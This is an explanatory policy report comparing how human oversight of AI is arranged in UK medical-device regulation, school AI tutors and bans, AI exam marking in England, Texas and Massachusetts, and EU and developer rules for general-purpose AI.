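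The society provides doctors with indemnity and legal support, so it would benefit if more claims went to software companies. Its complaint is still fair, because a contract can require a supplier to reimburse a hospital but does not decide whom the patient can sue or how a professional regulator treats the doctor. MHRA's *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that the commissioners agreed that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The commissioners may have stopped short of proposing reform because their job was to advise a device regulator, and only Parliament can rewrite the 1987 Act.

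### What the public wanted from oversight

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including clinicians, health care leaders, technology companies, patients and the public. This included 761 responses to an open call for evidence, so the total is not the sample size of an opinion poll. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views or a professional interest. The Commission also used nationally representative polling by Ipsos.

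The Health Foundation, an independent charity, studied public opinion in more depth. It held workshops with Ipsos in March and April 2026 for 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants made accuracy their top priority and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and no group of patients to receive worse care. Workshops with 78 people cannot show how common a view is across the country, but they give participants time to learn about the subject before forming an opinion.

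People seem to have meant more by meaningful oversight than catching errors. Hughes said patients wanted AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and wanted clear accountability when things go wrong. In their foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), she and Denniston wrote that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human connection alongside oversight. An accurate system that made decisions by itself might not satisfy them, even if an expert audited a sample. It would still matter to measure how many errors doctors catch, because a doctor who talked kindly to her patients might appear to satisfy them while signing every AI recommendation unread.

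If a system proved more accurate alone than with a doctor who sometimes overruled it, people who value both accuracy and oversight would have to choose between them. Staged authorisation postpones that choice because a new system starts under close supervision. People who support the early stages might not support a later one in which the software acts alone.

### What the government accepted, and what is not yet law

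The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) describes the first steps. The MHRA has opened a third phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme, to work out how to monitor devices after deployment. The agency has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them by risk. On staged authorisation, the government has committed only to exploring new pathways.

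Acceptance did not change the law, so the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still apply. Larger fines or other new enforcement powers would probably need legislation. Further guidance may not be binding, since MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* explains that the agency's guidance generally creates no legally enforceable responsibilities. A doctor in England who uses a scribe must still check every note and answer for its accuracy, and has no new legal protection if the tool gets worse without her knowledge.

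## AI in classrooms: England's product standards and US school bans

An AI tutor's answer can reach a pupil before any adult has seen it, unlike an AI-drafted medical note, which a doctor checks first. The pupil usually doesn't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. England's Department for Education has therefore asked providers to build much of the oversight into their products. New York City and Los Angeles have instead banned most pupils from using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) at school this year.

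### Teachers and pupils as users

English guidance treats teachers' use of AI very differently from pupils' use. The Department for Education sets out its position in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), a policy paper it has updated several times. The department's plain-language summary, *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), allows teachers to use AI to plan lessons, mark work and give feedback. They must check what the AI produces, and "the final responsibility always rests with them and their school or college".

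The Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a set of training videos for school staff, says teachers should treat AI output as a first draft, compare it with trusted sources such as exam board specifications, look for bias and adapt it to their class. They should not use AI to predict pupils' progress or to make summative judgements, which sum up what a pupil has achieved. The department is also cautious about using AI for feedback, because a language model may respond differently to the same work each time and because teachers get to know their pupils by marking. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reports that the department's guidance limits teachers' AI marking to low-stakes work such as quizzes and homework.

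This is case-by-case review by someone who knows the subject and can do it before the lesson. The training cites a 2024 study by the Education Endowment Foundation, a research charity, in which AI cut teachers' planning time by 31% with no significant difference in the quality of the materials.

However, some errors show up only across many outputs. In another module of the Department for Education's training, the researcher Victoria Hedlund describes giving AI an education, health and care plan, which sets out support for a child with special needs. The AI picked social stories for girls and Lego therapy for boys. Either suggestion looks reasonable on its own, so a teacher who reviewed one lesson plan at a time would have no reason to object.

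The Victorian Department of Education in Australia is stricter about some of this work. Its policy follows a national framework that education ministers released in December 2023. Schools must direct staff not to use generative AI to communicate with pupils and parents in ways that replace teachers' own voice and professional judgement. That could rule out an AI-written school report even if the teacher had read it first.

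English schools can choose whether to let pupils use AI themselves. Schools that allow it should supervise pupils closely, pick tools with filtering and safety features, and enforce age limits, which exclude under-18s from many AI products. The training cites a 2025 survey in which only 12% of parents thought AI should be used in lessons, and notes that parents are most uncomfortable about pupils using it unsupervised.

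### Oversight built into the product

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards, contains the detailed expectations for AI tutors. The department first published the standards in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, Phillipson said that high-profile cases had alerted the world to a possible link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm. She also wanted AI to "encourage, not spoon feed".

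An AI tutor should filter out harmful content throughout a conversation, however long it lasts. The filter should recognise misspellings and other languages, and adjust to the pupil's age and any special needs. It should still work if the pupil logs in to their school account on their own phone.

The tutor should also log what pupils type and its replies. It should alert staff if a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful content, or discloses something that suggests they are at risk. Before a school can activate the product, it should have to enter contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the staff member who leads on child protection.

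Other standards restrict how the tutor teaches. It should start with a hint or a partial step, and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". Teachers should get reports of "cognitive offloading", meaning pupils handing their thinking to the software, for example by pasting text into an answer box. The tutor should not flatter pupils or use phrases such as "I think" and "You can trust me", because the department does not want children to treat software as a friend. Sessions should have a time limit that pupils cannot bypass. A teacher can override it but must record why.

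Some of these expectations are hard to turn into software. For example, a pupil who types "is it 7?" may have made a genuine attempt or just guessed. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites visual examples of what the standards could mean in practice, for an online resource the university is developing with the department.

The alerts also do not cover ordinary mistakes. If the AI tutor explains fractions wrongly, the teacher gets no alert, because the content is neither harmful nor inappropriate. The department expects providers to test that their products perform as intended, but during the lesson only the pupil is in a position to check the answer. A teacher could read a sample of the logs afterwards, as the tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* did, but the standards do not include this step.

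### Who acts on an alert, and how soon

The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring*, a separate standard for schools, assigns the human roles. The safeguarding lead is responsible for any child protection concerns that monitoring reveals. IT staff maintain the system and produce its reports, senior leaders oversee those reports, and governors have overall strategic responsibility. Staff in a room where pupils are using devices should do some monitoring in person and pass concerns to the safeguarding lead.

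Under this standard, schools should receive reports of high-risk incidents immediately and reports of incidents in general at least weekly. Under the vaguer product standards, products should send high-risk alerts to the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale". Neither document sets a deadline for the person who receives the alert. The training tells staff to act immediately on any concern about a child's welfare, but they cannot act on an alert that nobody has opened.

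Each school therefore has to decide how quickly someone must open an alert, who covers when the safeguarding lead is teaching or ill, and whether anyone reads alerts in the evening. It also decides whether to buy monitoring software or rely on staff watching screens. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026) advises schools to base their choice on their own risk assessment. This flexibility makes sense for a system that includes both village primary schools and large colleges, but it means that one school could respond to a message in ten minutes while another with the same AI tutor responds to the same message the next morning.

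### A conversation that turns to self-harm

Suppose a 14-year-old using an AI maths tutor on a school laptop gets stuck and types that she is useless and no one will help. A few messages later, she writes that she has been cutting herself.

The tutor should detect signs of distress in both messages. "No one will help" is one of the department's examples of a phrase to look for, and any mention of self-harm is another sign. The product also has to account for context, since a pupil in an English lesson might type similar words about a character in a novel.

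The filter should block anything that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it, and the pupil should be told why in language suited to her age. But she has disclosed something without asking for anything, so a notice about blocked content might feel like a rebuke. The mental health standard calls for a supportive reply that neither validates what she is doing nor treats her as ill. The reply should direct her to human help, such as a teacher, her family or a crisis service.

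The tutor should refer her to a person. It should not promise secrecy or encourage her to say more, because the department does not want products to elicit personal disclosures. The provider would also have to make sure that the time limit did not end the session during the exchange.

Meanwhile, the product should send a safeguarding flag to the school. During a lesson, the class teacher may also receive an alert and can quietly go over to the pupil. The teacher should speak to the safeguarding lead straight away. The lead can then read the exchange, talk to the pupil and decide what to do under the school's child protection policy. The school should record what it did and the result.

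If the pupil is at home at 10 p.m., the software should respond in the same way, but the alert may go unread until morning. The department lists a spike in night-time use among the signs of distress, so it evidently expects some pupils to use these products late. Until someone reads the alert, the pupil has only the help the software suggested, and a crisis line that answers at night would be more useful than a teacher's name.

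All of this depends on the product detecting a disclosure. A pupil who writes only that she "did it again last night" may not trigger an alert, and the standards set no minimum share of disclosures that a product must detect.

### How binding the English documents are

| Document | Main audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety standards | Providers | Guidance |
| Policy paper | Schools and colleges | Statement of the government's position, partly based on copyright and data protection law |
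| Staff training | School and college staff | Advice |
| Filtering and monitoring standard | Schools and colleges | Guidance that they should already be following |
| *Keeping children safe in education* | Schools and colleges | Statutory guidance |

The strongest of these is the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), whose current edition took effect on 1 September 2026. Schools must have regard to it, which in practice means they need a good reason to depart from it. The online safety chapter of the current edition, *KCSIE 2026* (2026), tells governors to make sure their school has appropriate filtering and monitoring and reviews it at least once a year. It refers schools to the product standards and the monitoring standard but lets each school judge what is appropriate.

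In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Bailey (2026) described the product standards as safeguards that AI developers "must meet". But the department publishes them as guidance, and the text mostly uses "should" and "expect". A provider that ignored them might lose customers, but it would face a penalty only if it also broke a law. Data protection law applies to any product that handles pupils' personal data. The Online Safety Act covers AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites, so an AI tutor that does neither may fall outside it.

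### Thirty conversations at once

"Close supervision" is difficult when 30 pupils are each talking to an AI tutor. At one exchange per pupil per minute, a 50-minute lesson produces 1,500 exchanges. A teacher would need more than four hours to read them all at ten seconds each. She can walk round and look at screens during the lesson, but she will see only a small fraction of what the tutor tells her class.

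Teachers have never heard every conversation in a classroom, but they notice who has gone quiet or looks upset. Watching pupils in this way may reveal more about a pupil in distress than reading her messages does. It is much less useful for spotting a wrong explanation, because a pupil who has just learned something false often looks content.

Alerts help teachers monitor more conversations than they could read, but they also create work. Suppose a school's pupils have 5,000 conversations with the tutor each week, and five of these include a serious disclosure. If the software catches 90% of the disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, the safeguarding lead will receive about 54 alerts a week, of which four or five are real. After 20 false alarms in a row, she may read the next alert less carefully. The software would still miss a disclosure about once a fortnight. The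 provider could reduce the false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more disclosures.

### Monitoring and pupils' privacy

To produce these alerts, the product has to record everything pupils type, including things they would not tell a teacher. The monitoring standard also recommends that schools be able to trace activity to an individual. Schools should tell everyone on their network about the monitoring, such as with a message at each login. Some pupils may write about self-harm because they hope an adult will notice, but others will keep quiet or confide in a chatbot that the school cannot see.

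The department tries to protect privacy by limiting what each member of staff sees. Teachers should receive figures on how long each pupil used the product and how personal the exchanges were, but not the messages themselves. The provider should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and let only authorised staff see it.

That seems a reasonable compromise for serious disclosures, since the safeguarding lead needs the pupil's actual words to judge the danger. The routine figures are harder to justify. A record of how emotionally involved a 12-year-old is with her AI maths tutor is itself sensitive, and a teacher who cannot see the messages will struggle to interpret it.

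Other authorities are more wary of this kind of monitoring. The EU bans most software that reads pupils' emotions from their faces, whereas England's standards expect software to look for distress in what pupils write. In March 2026, ABC7 New York reported that the city's schools had told staff not to use AI for counselling, behavioural monitoring or grading (*New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders*). The distress monitoring that England's department expects in an AI tutor might therefore conflict with New York's guidance.

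### How much product design can do

Better product design would leave staff with less to notice. If an AI tutor gives hints before answers, the teacher has less copying to catch. Pupils may also confide less in a tutor that never poses as a friend, which would leave staff fewer such messages to read. These features work for all 30 pupils in a class at once, even at 10 p.m. This is the best argument for the English approach, because no school could afford enough adults to do the same job.

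But a design fault, such as an update that weakens the filter, also affects every pupil who uses the product. The department expects providers to test each new version before release and to give buyers evidence that the product meets the standards. Schools then have to judge that evidence, but few have anyone who can evaluate a language model.

Schools can still run simple tests. Under the monitoring standard, they are already meant to check their web filters and log who tested what. They could do the same with an AI tutor by typing in a fictional disclosure one evening and recording who responds and when, which would test the staff rota as well as the software.

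### Restricting access in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school pupils, from the programme for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. TechSpot reports that high school students can use only approved tools, in supervised pilots or career programmes, and will have AI literacy lessons twice a year. The city has also banned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

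Los Angeles went further a few hours later. According to K-12 Dive, the district has restricted generative AI for all its students during the 2026–27 school year while it reviews safeguards. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship and reading the district's rules. LAist reports that this use had to be under school supervision. The restriction ends that access, at least on the devices the district issues.

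Both restrictions are district policies, not state or federal laws, and apply for one school year. In Los Angeles, the elected school board had voted in June to limit screen time without restricting AI, and had set up a committee to recommend an AI policy. Officials announced the moratorium at the committee's first meeting, which, according to Dale (2026), surprised board members. Other districts may adopt similar restrictions. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium.

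New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, explained at a press conference that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Axios describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies have found that personalised AI tutors can improve learning, while others have linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The mixed results strengthen the case for England's limits on full answers, but they do not show that those limits work.

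A ban would solve the problem of thirty simultaneous conversations if schools could enforce it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, who thinks it may be impossible to turn generative AI off for a whole school. Search engines, presentation software, translation apps and text-to-speech tools now use it. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above search results, but students cannot easily avoid reading them. Teachers would also have to decide whether pupils still learning English may keep their translation apps.

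Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that favours caution about AI in schools, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that AI is everywhere and so schools should not try to ban it. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. This is plausible for districts as large as these two, and restrictions might achieve more than guidance that providers are free to ignore. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, hopes the pause will produce ideas for building safe products, though she would prefer schools or communities to set their own policies.

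The restrictions have little effect on what pupils do on their own phones at home, where no safeguarding lead will get an alert. They also make it harder to learn whether supervised use can be safe, because a district cannot study how its pupils use a tool it has blocked. New York's high school pilots may provide some evidence, but the behaviour of 16-year-olds will be a poor guide to whether an eight-year-old should have an AI tutor.

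## AI marking of exams in England, Texas and Massachusetts

A wrong exam mark can keep a pupil out of college, whereas a teacher can correct an AI tutor's mistake in the next lesson. England requires a person to decide the mark in every regulated qualification. Texas and Massachusetts let software score the written answers in their state tests, and people check only a share of them. The stakes are higher for GCSEs and A-levels because universities and employers rely on the grades, while a nine-year-old's state test score mostly informs her school and parents.

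### England: a person decides the mark

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations in England, including the main exam boards, which together issue around 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that marking decisions require human judgement. It also took the precautionary view that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in AI marking could make results unfair.

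The requirement for a human marker comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which is much older than the current AI boom. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". According to the notice, the rule also applies when a school or college marks the work itself. Ofqual does not count software as AI if it only applies fixed rules written by experts, so a program that gives one mark for the word "oxygen" is allowed.

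Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. The "regulatory approach remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

Exam boards have turned the rule into instructions for markers. NCFE, which mainly offers vocational qualifications, requires assessors to review every submission in full and check that the AI's output is factually accurate, unbiased and consistent with the assessment criteria, and it holds them accountable for the mark. NCFE admits that these checks use up some of the time AI saves. It cites guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, that AI can complement marking. JCQ applies that guidance mostly to coursework and other assessments outside the exam hall.

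Even an assessor who reads the whole essay may anchor on the AI's mark if she sees it first. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, compares this kind of review with a design in which the examiner and the software mark separately and a reviewer looks at any answer where their marks differ. That design avoids anchoring and checks the examiner. In most English exams a single examiner marks each answer, and nobody checks the mark unless the exam board samples it or the school queries it. A separate AI mark would add a check that most answers don't get now, though it would not reduce the number of examiners.

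Ofqual supports work on this kind of quality assurance but has not settled how much human involvement would be enough if AI did the main marking. Williamson says using AI as a "sole or primary marker" is non-compliant, which goes slightly further than the 2023 letter. The Texas system would probably be non-compliant under either wording, because no person reads most of the answers.

### Texas: the software marks first

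Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, in 2023 and now asks six to seven times as many open-ended questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year, because software would score every answer first. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the process:

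1. The agency tries out new questions on pupils, whose answers do not count towards their results.
2. Educators agree on scores for sample answers that clearly show what each score looks like.
3. Human scorers train on these samples and must pass a qualifying test. The agency trains the software on trial answers and the scores people gave them.
4. The agency tests the software on trial answers it has not processed before. It must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar spread.
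5. In the real test, the software scores every answer written in English. People score all the answers in the Spanish version.
6. At least 25% of the English answers in each grade and subject go to human scorers as well. If a person scores an answer, that score stands.

According to The Texas Tribune, the agency built the system from 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring.

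The software sends two kinds of difficult answer to people. It estimates how likely its score is to match a human's and passes on answers with a low estimate, which often lie on the border between two scores. It also flags unusual answers, such as those that are very short, mostly copied from the question, off topic or full of words that did not appear in its training examples. The agency uses human scores to monitor the software every day during the scoring period.

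The Texas Education Agency does not make clear whether the flagged answers count towards the 25%. If they do, fewer of the human-scored answers are randomly selected, and only randomly selected answers show how well the software handles ordinary work. The agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that every question met the performance criteria on a random sample. The software did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which the agency took as evidence that the right ones were going to human scorers. That is a fair reading, but a confidence estimate doesn't flag answers the software scores wrongly with high confidence, so the random checks have to find those.

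England could not easily copy this approach. Exam boards there write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out on pupils first, so they would have no marked answers to train a marking model on before exam day. Most pupils also write by hand. A general-purpose language model could work from the mark scheme without such training, but Williamson notes that examiners would need more evidence that its marks were valid.

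### The Massachusetts scoring error

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test, MCAS, did not match their essays. She told her principal and the district. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then looked at three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The software had given the third essay 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it 6.

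The state education department learned of the problem because it sends districts preliminary results each summer and gives them time to report mistakes. Its contractor, Cognia, found that a technical fault had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. Cognia rescored them, and the department rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. The department had resolved the problem by early August, about three weeks after the teacher spoke up. It described the effect as one or two students per affected district, but its totals give an average of nearly ten essays per district.

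People had scored 10% of the essays to check the software. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. A small sample in Utah's prescription trial might contain no errors, but this one almost certainly contained many. The department did not explain in its statement why nobody noticed them.

A likely reason is that the errors were hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreements between human and software scores. The check covered about 75,000 essays. If the two scores normally differed by two or more points on only 1% of them, staff would already have had about 750 large gaps to explain. Another 140 might have looked like a slightly worse year, especially if staff watched the overall agreement rate instead of reading the essays with large gaps.

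The teacher could compare each score with the essay and with what she knew of the child who wrote it. A zero for a good essay is also easy to notice, whereas a 4 instead of a 5 would have been harder to spot. ClassCloud, an education newsletter, reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had taken points from pupils who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. If the report is right, the errors followed a pattern that someone could have searched for.

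Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for such important results. With a 25% check, human scorers would have read about 350 of the faulty essays, but correcting the other 1,050 would still have depended on someone noticing the pattern. Sending every full-length essay with a score of zero to a person might help more, and would have caught the worst of the three Lowell errors with little extra work.

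### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of answers to which the software and the examiner give the same mark. Suppose both mark 100 answers out of 2:

| | Software gives 0 | Software gives 1 | Software gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examiner gives 0** | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| **Examiner gives 1** | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| **Examiner gives 2** | 0 | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 15 + 50 + 15 answers, so exact agreement is 80%. But software that gave every answer 1 mark would agree with this examiner on 60% of answers.

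Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large differences more heavily. It squares the difference between the two marks on each answer, adds up the squares and compares the total with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed total ÷ total expected by chance)

In the table, 20 answers differ by one mark, so the observed total of squared differences is 20 × 1² = 20. If the software had given out the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, on average 48 answers would have differed by one mark and eight by two. The expected total is therefore 48 × 1² + 8 × 2² = 80. Kappa is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the software that always gives 1 mark scores 0.

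If four of the 20 disagreements had been between 0 and 2, with the overall spread of marks unchanged, exact agreement would still be 80%, but the observed total would rise to 32 and kappa would fall to 0.60. Kappa is therefore the better measure for catching serious mistakes. However, no single kappa threshold suits every exam. Williamson cites guidance that exam designers should justify a threshold according to what the exam measures and how people will use the results.

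Neither measure would have made the errors in Massachusetts easy to detect. The 1,400 faulty scores were 0.19% of the total, so they could have lowered exact agreement by at most a fifth of a percentage point.

### Errors that fall on one group

High overall agreement can also hide poor marking for a minority of pupils. Suppose 1,000 pupils take a test and 50 are still learning English. If the software agrees with examiners on only 50% of these pupils' answers but 90% of everyone else's, overall agreement is still 88%.

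The direction of errors also matters. When two examiners disagree, the cause is often a quirk of one of them, and another pupil may gain from a different examiner's quirk. Software applies the same tendency to everyone. If it gives spelling more weight than examiners do, it may mark down every pupil who has good ideas but spells badly. Such a pupil could lose a mark on question after question, and adding more questions would not average out the loss.

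Researchers look for bias by comparing the average gap between human and AI marks in different groups. They can also compare pupils whom human markers place at the same underlying level, so that real differences in performance don't look like bias. In a 2024 study that Williamson describes, Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score essays without giving it any examples. The gap between its scores and human scores varied with the writer's predicted race or ethnicity, and the researchers could not determine which features of the essays were responsible. Newer models may do better, but each would have to be checked.

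This is difficult for small groups. If 2% of pupils were new to English, a set of 3,000 trial answers like the one in Texas would contain about 60 of theirs, and the agency needs most of the set for training. Human marks are also an imperfect standard. If examiners undervalue a dialect, software trained on their marks may learn to do the same, and high agreement between them will then partly reflect this shared bias.

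### Whether a mark needs human judgement

Williamson defines academic judgement as deliberately thinking about what another person has thought. She argues that no current AI system does this, even if its marks closely match an examiner's. Even a weak examiner can understand the sentences in an essay, while software may reach the right mark from features unrelated to what the exam is meant to test. She cites studies in which AI scoring systems gave undeserved credit to essays with shuffled words or impressive-sounding nonsense. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models, so the findings about accuracy have probably dated faster than her argument about judgement.

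Another argument concerns public trust. An article in Tes setting out Ofqual's case describes exams as an implied social contract, in which pupils accept standardised tests because they expect the results to have value. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's observation that the public tolerates random marking errors better than biased ones. A program that undermarks thousands of pupils in the same way looks like an injustice rather than the bad luck of drawing a harsh examiner.

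Critics reply that human marking is not very consistent either. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites fatigue and markers whose standards drift over time. In research published in 2018, Ofqual estimated how likely a candidate was to receive the grade that senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability was 96% for one mathematics qualification, but 52% for one in English language and literature. Most of the remaining candidates would have been one grade out, which can decide a university place.

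The association, whose members include technology providers, also cites a project in which AI marks matched moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because agreeing on a short answer worth two marks is much easier than agreeing on an essay worth 40, and the 2018 research measured final grades instead of individual marks.

Some philosophers add that it is unfair to demand full explanations from software, because people cannot fully explain their own decisions either. Williamson replies with the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's point that institutions are designed to make up for individuals' weaknesses. Examiners have training, shared standards and supervisors who monitor their marking. This is a good answer to the claim that an opaque human marker is no better than opaque software. But it doesn't show that the marker must be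 human, because an exam board could apply similar checks to software, as Texas has partly done.

The case for a human marker is strongest where marking requires judgement, as with a history essay. It is weak for a one-word science answer, because experts have made nearly all the judgements before any pupil sits the exam. Ofqual's rule only partly follows this distinction. It allows a system with fixed rules to mark the science answer without a human marker, but not a language model, however accurate the model is on that question.

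Replacing examiners could also cause problems that agreement statistics don't measure. Many examiners in England are practising teachers who use what they learn from marking in their classrooms. If exam boards hired far fewer of them, schools would lose some of that knowledge, and fewer people could take over if the software failed during summer marking.

### Appeals

An appeal is a retrospective review that starts with the person affected. In Texas, a parent who doubts a score can ask the school district to request a rescore by a human scorer. For up to three-quarters of answers, the rescore would be the first time a person had read them. The family or district pays a fee unless the score changes.

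In England, a school usually asks the exam board for a review of marking on the pupil's behalf. The reviewer corrects errors but may not replace one reasonable mark with another, and the result can go down as well as up. Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers reviews, so AI cannot be the sole reviewer either.

Unlike a random check, an appeal can draw on the knowledge of a pupil or teacher, who may know that an essay was much better than its mark. But somebody has to suspect a mistake, obtain the pupil's answer and be willing to risk the fee. Families who know the system are more likely to do this, and hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) can therefore show what happened to the results that schools challenged, but not how often examiners were wrong about the rest.

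The Lowell teacher's complaint about a few essays led Cognia to look for the same fault across the state, and pupils in 144 other districts got their scores corrected without having to ask. Any exam board that uses AI marking should treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a software fault and search for other answers the fault may have affected.

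## General-purpose AI: oversight without a supervising professional

General-purpose AI is a model or assistant that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one sector, so legislators cannot easily name a profession to supervise it. A pupil who gets the wrong exam mark may have a teacher who notices, but a woman who pastes her blood test results into a chatbot at home has nobody to catch a mistake. The existing rules mostly apply to the companies that develop the models and to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Much of the remaining regulation of its use comes from the developers' own terms.

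### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The chapter does not require anyone to review a model's outputs to users.

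The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that it concerns models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A model is the trained software underlying a system, which is the product people use. Article 14, the Act's human oversight rule, applies to systems. Signatories do agree to consider other software that they can foresee the model being integrated into.

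CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

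The part of the Code closest to human oversight covers loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer could prevent this completely and still have a chatbot that told a user to take too much paracetamol. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, which might include a medical error that the chatbot repeated to millions of people but would not include one user's overdose.

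### When an assistant becomes a high-risk system

A general assistant can become part of a high-risk system if someone uses it for a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose a company builds software on a general-purpose model to rank university applicants. The company then takes on the provider's oversight duties, and the university that buys the software takes on the deployer's. The model's developer must give the company documentation but has no duty to supervise admissions.

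If the university instead asks an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. This applies to any organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. The university would have to make sure that the system's design let staff oversee it effectively, although it cannot redesign the chatbot and may know little about how it produces a score. The original developer must cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

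A developer's usage policy could therefore affect who has the oversight duty. If the developer bans admissions ranking, a university that does it anyway has clearly changed the intended purpose. It is less clear if the developer allows ranking on condition that a qualified person reviews the results. The Act defines intended purpose partly by what the provider writes in its instructions and sales materials, so a regulator might decide that this developer was offering a high-risk system from the start. This argument is untested because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

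These rules do not cover the woman with the blood test results. The Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a general assistant does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question.

### Oversight by contract

Developers' usage policies are more specific than the Act about who should check a general-purpose model's output. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both introduced new versions in November 2026. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.

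| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A qualified person reviews diagnoses, treatment recommendations and interpretations of someone's symptoms or test results | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" in tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence; a human reviews high-stakes medical actions |
| Law | A qualified person reviews advice on someone's rights or case, and documents they will sign or file | The same involvement in tools that give tailored advice; a human reviews high-stakes legal actions |
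| Education | A qualified person reviews admissions decisions, findings of misconduct, and grades that determine admission, graduation or certification | A human reviews high-stakes actions in education |
| Timing | Before anyone receives the advice or acts on the decision | Not specified |

In its contract with customers, Anthropic requires a human reviewer to "meaningfully review" each recommendation and to have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the person affected must know that AI was involved.

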